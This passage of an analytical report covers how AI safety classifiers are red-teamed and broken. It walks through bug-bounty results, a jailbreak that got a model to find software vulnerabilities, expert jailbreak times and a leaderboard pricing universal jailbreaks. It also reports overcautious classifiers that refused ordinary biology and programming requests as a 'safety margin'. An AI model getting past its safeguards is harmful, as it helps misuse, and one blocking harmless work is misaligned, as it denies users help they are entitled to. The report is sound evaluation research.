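| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design, and nobody found a strategy that worked on all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that it is the most robust of the four, but testers found too few breaks to be confident of this. If it were as easy to break as the exchange classifier, testers would still have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one break in 198,000 queries. If it were as easy to break as the first design, the chance would have been about 12%. The bounties, the questions and the chatbot being protected also varied between tests. The evidence for the saving in computation is much stronger.

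Bounty programmes can also miss working attacks. No paid tester found a strategy that worked on all eight questions against the third design, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The redesign also added settings. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The team also chose how many tokens to average over when training the probe (16), which of the chatbot's layers to read (all of them), and the score at which the probe passes an exchange on. In an earlier experiment, a search picked the best weights using the same jailbreaks that were used to measure the result, which makes the result look slightly too good. But equal weights did almost as well, so the weights probably need little tuning.

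### What a threshold does to ordinary users

The 2025 system refused 0.38% of queries and the new one refuses 0.05%, which on ten million queries means 38,000 refusals and 5,000. Cunningham and colleagues present this as a large improvement, and for users it is. But little of it came from the redesign, because when they ran the old design themselves, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, or 7,300 queries in ten million. The 0.38% came from different classifiers, with different rules, on earlier traffic.

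Nearly all of these refusals probably affect harmless users. Suppose 100 of the ten million queries are serious attempts to get help with a weapon, and the classifier catches every one. Then 4,900 of 5,000 refusals would be mistakes, or 37,900 of 38,000. If a looser threshold would have caught 90 of the 100, the developer has to decide whether catching the other ten justifies the additional mistakes. That depends on how much harm each attempt could do, which the developer can't learn from the classifier's training data.

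Anthropic made this choice very differently for Claude Fable 5, a more capable model released in June 2026. It added classifiers for cybersecurity and most of biology, and when one flags a request, a weaker model answers instead. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin", and that this margin is much larger than in any earlier release. According to Puresource News, at most 5% of early sessions switched to the weaker model. This figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many queries, but it suggests that the newer model did not keep the low refusal rate.

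### A break, a repair and its side effects

The US government placed export controls on Fable 5 three days after its release. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone.

The company then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Access resumed on July 1, less than three weeks after the suspension, but the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

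Anthropic argued that the break had been minor. Its staff gave the same task to eight other models, some much weaker, and all of them could write the same demonstration. In a statement during the suspension, Anthropic said that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. The company had an obvious interest in making these arguments, but comparing a model with weaker ones is a sensible test of whether a jailbreak gives attackers anything new.

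Fable 5 initially blocked almost all biology questions, including ordinary ones about symptoms and laboratory results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the several weeks staff spent rewriting the constitution, consulting internal and external experts, producing new training data and retraining the classifier. Biology questions then triggered the switch to a weaker model about 85% less often. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but does not report how many it misses.

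A program could have done the retraining, much as Peng and colleagues automated their rapid repairs. The slow part was deciding which questions about viruses or toxins a stranger should be able to ask, a policy decision that the experts were there to help make.

### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested companies' safeguards since 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems answered almost as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards.

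However, the attacks had become harder to find. The institute tested two models released six months apart on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert took 10 minutes to break the earlier model and more than 7 hours to break the later one.

That figure is less precise than it sounds. The expert broke the earlier model with an attack that was already public, while the later model required a new one. The 10 minutes therefore exclude the time someone else spent inventing the first attack. If the 7-hour attack became public, the next person might also need only minutes until the developer fixed the weakness. Davies (2025), a member of the institute's testing team, calls expert time "a pretty rough metric" in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*.

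The time needed to break a model also varies with the request. Davies reports that one model took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours.

These differences seem to come mostly from how much work each company has done. In a public attack contest, a model's score on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. Davies attributes the progress to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers and special training. If that is right, developers can't rely on greater capability alone to make models secure.

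UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that a later automated attack also succeeded against Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers, and that both companies have since developed countermeasures.

### What it costs to break a model

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, has tried to put a price on each model's defences. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 components of known jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. They combined these into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. They tested the attacks with harmful requests about chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

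Each attack first had to work on at least half of 8 requests per area, then on at least half of 24 more, before it was tried on the full set of 72. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one area. A model "held" if none of the 1,500 attacks was universal.

| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
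|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The gap between the two pairs is far too large to be due to chance in sampling. The tester's experience also made a large difference for the weaker pair. On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random combinations worked, compared with 77% of the chosen ones.

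For the stronger pair, none of the 1,000 random attempts succeeded, but the true success rate could still be about 0.3%. The components allow more than 100 million combinations, so that rate would mean over 300,000 working attacks. All 500 chosen attacks also failed, which makes that many working attacks unlikely but doesn't rule out a smaller number.

The grading also made it hard for an attack to count. Three automatic graders judged each answer, and together they missed 23.6% of the successes that human judges found. If they missed successes equally often on every request, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured 75%, and one that worked on 90% would probably not have counted. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some jailbreaks, but think the ranking would stay the same.

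More importantly, they left out all attacks that adapt to the target's responses. The leaderboard is therefore a static evaluation, the kind of test that made many earlier defences look stronger than they were. Timm and colleagues call their standard a minimum, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes it as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Passing the test is therefore only modest evidence that a system is strong, although failing it is strong evidence of weakness.

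GPT-5.5 withstood the same 1,500 attacks in FAR.AI's test, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for it. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied for AISI's test. OpenAI may have repaired the weakness before FAR.AI's test, or FAR.AI's fixed set of attacks may have missed it.

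The prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so $58 covers running the attacks but not developing the tools. On the other hand, an attacker with the tester's experience would have needed only one or two attempts on Grok 4.5.

Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct, and a jailbreak can make a model worse at its task. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions under two of the attacks that had beaten their first design. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and 49% under the other. This loss of accuracy gives some extra protection, but developers can't rely on it. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which the loss disappears as models become more capable.

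### Results for newer models

In their latest reports, the companies describe further progress, mostly measured by their own tests. OpenAI writes that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in its collection of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the two tests seem to give very different impressions of that model. OpenAI's attacks may be harder, or the 59% may measure the model's own refusals without the classifiers around it. A refusal rate is hard to interpret unless we know which attacks and which layers of the defence it covers.

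In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, a technical report published with the model, OpenAI describes a routine of internal and external attacks followed by repairs. It also replays jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that old weaknesses have not returned, and runs new automated attacks. The work is partly automated, but OpenAI has to start it again with each model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 calls the model's cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. At the end of June, the company knew of no universal jailbreak for it. For its successor, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports no evidence of a jailbreak at the highest severity level, critical, which does not rule out less severe ones. The company chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because it is better at cyberattacks, though its classifiers block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's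 did at launch.

### Who does the work

Few organisations have the staff for this. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations in 2020 for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The survey predates today's chatbots and is weak evidence about the large AI companies, but those companies' customers may still be in a similar position.

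In the month before Fable 5's release, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. After the suspension, it began setting up a team to watch for reports of jailbreaks around the clock, and opened a programme for outsiders to submit them. Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of the two best models to more than a year of testing and improvement at each company.

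Old attacks keep working when nobody repairs the defences. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, refused every undisguised harmful request. But a public jailbreak written for its predecessor worked on it unchanged, and attackers with little skill succeeded 98–100% of the time in every area tested.

Repairs also tend to help only in the area where people make them. The attacks the tester chose included ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

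### What company records leave out

A company can count the requests that its classifiers block, but it can't count missed attacks that nobody reports. A successful jailbreak may look like an ordinary conversation in the logs. Refusals might therefore fall because the classifier has become more accurate or easier to fool. Human testing helps distinguish the two, but only for the attacks that testers try.

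The number of hours has similar limits. Cunningham and colleagues estimated testing time from usage logs and relied on testers' own reports for how long each successful attack took. The company also chose the questions, the bounties and the level of detail that counted as harmful. Counting an answer as harmful if it had only half the detail of an unprotected model's answer was a fairly strict standard for the defence, but success on six of the eight questions might matter a great deal to an attacker who needed only those six.

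Companies keep some details secret to avoid helping attackers. Sharma and colleagues omit parts of their method for this reason. This is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the work or finding out which choices mattered most.

The published accounts also omit how many staff hours went into the rules and thresholds and how many versions failed. They don't compare a carefully tuned classifier with one that a program built from the same rules without further help. They show that Anthropic and OpenAI keep adjusting their defences by hand, but not how much of that adjustment was necessary.

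### Whether rising costs are enough

One reading of this evidence is that every defence eventually breaks. AISI's record supports this, and Anthropic says that full robustness is probably impossible for any model. By the standards of cryptography, a defence should withstand far more than 7 hours of one expert's work. No universal jailbreak for Fable 5 was known in its first weeks, but this is a weak counterexample because some earlier systems also survived until somebody tried harder.

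On the other reading, a defence only has to make attacks take more time or money than they are worth. Most physical security works this way, and the increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours would then be real progress. According to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, was until recently fairly pessimistic about defences against misuse. His organisation's leaderboard now uses cost as its main measure. This seems a better way to compare defences than counting broken systems, which would treat a $58 break and a $14,000 one the same.

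But finding a jailbreak can take much longer than using it. If one person spends 7 hours finding an attack and 1,000 others copy it, the average search time is about 25 seconds per person. A useful measure would therefore also include how easily the attack spreads, how long it works before it is fixed, and what it lets people do. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks covers several of these points. It includes how much more a jailbreak lets the user do than existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it.

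Attackers can also choose which model to attack. If Grok 4.5 and Fable 5 could help equally well with some task, an attacker could get that help for about $58 by attacking Grok 4.5, however much Anthropic spent on its classifiers. Strong safeguards are therefore most useful on a model with a dangerous capability that no weaker or less protected model has yet.

That advantage is temporary. AISI argues that safeguards can delay misuse long enough for governments and others to prepare, and calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". In its report, which covers models released up to October 2025, AISI estimates that closed models lead open ones by four to eight months. Anyone who downloads an open model can cheaply remove its refusal training and switch off any classifiers. If the lead stays about the same, even an unbreakable safeguard on the best closed model would keep a new capability from attackers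 for less than a year.
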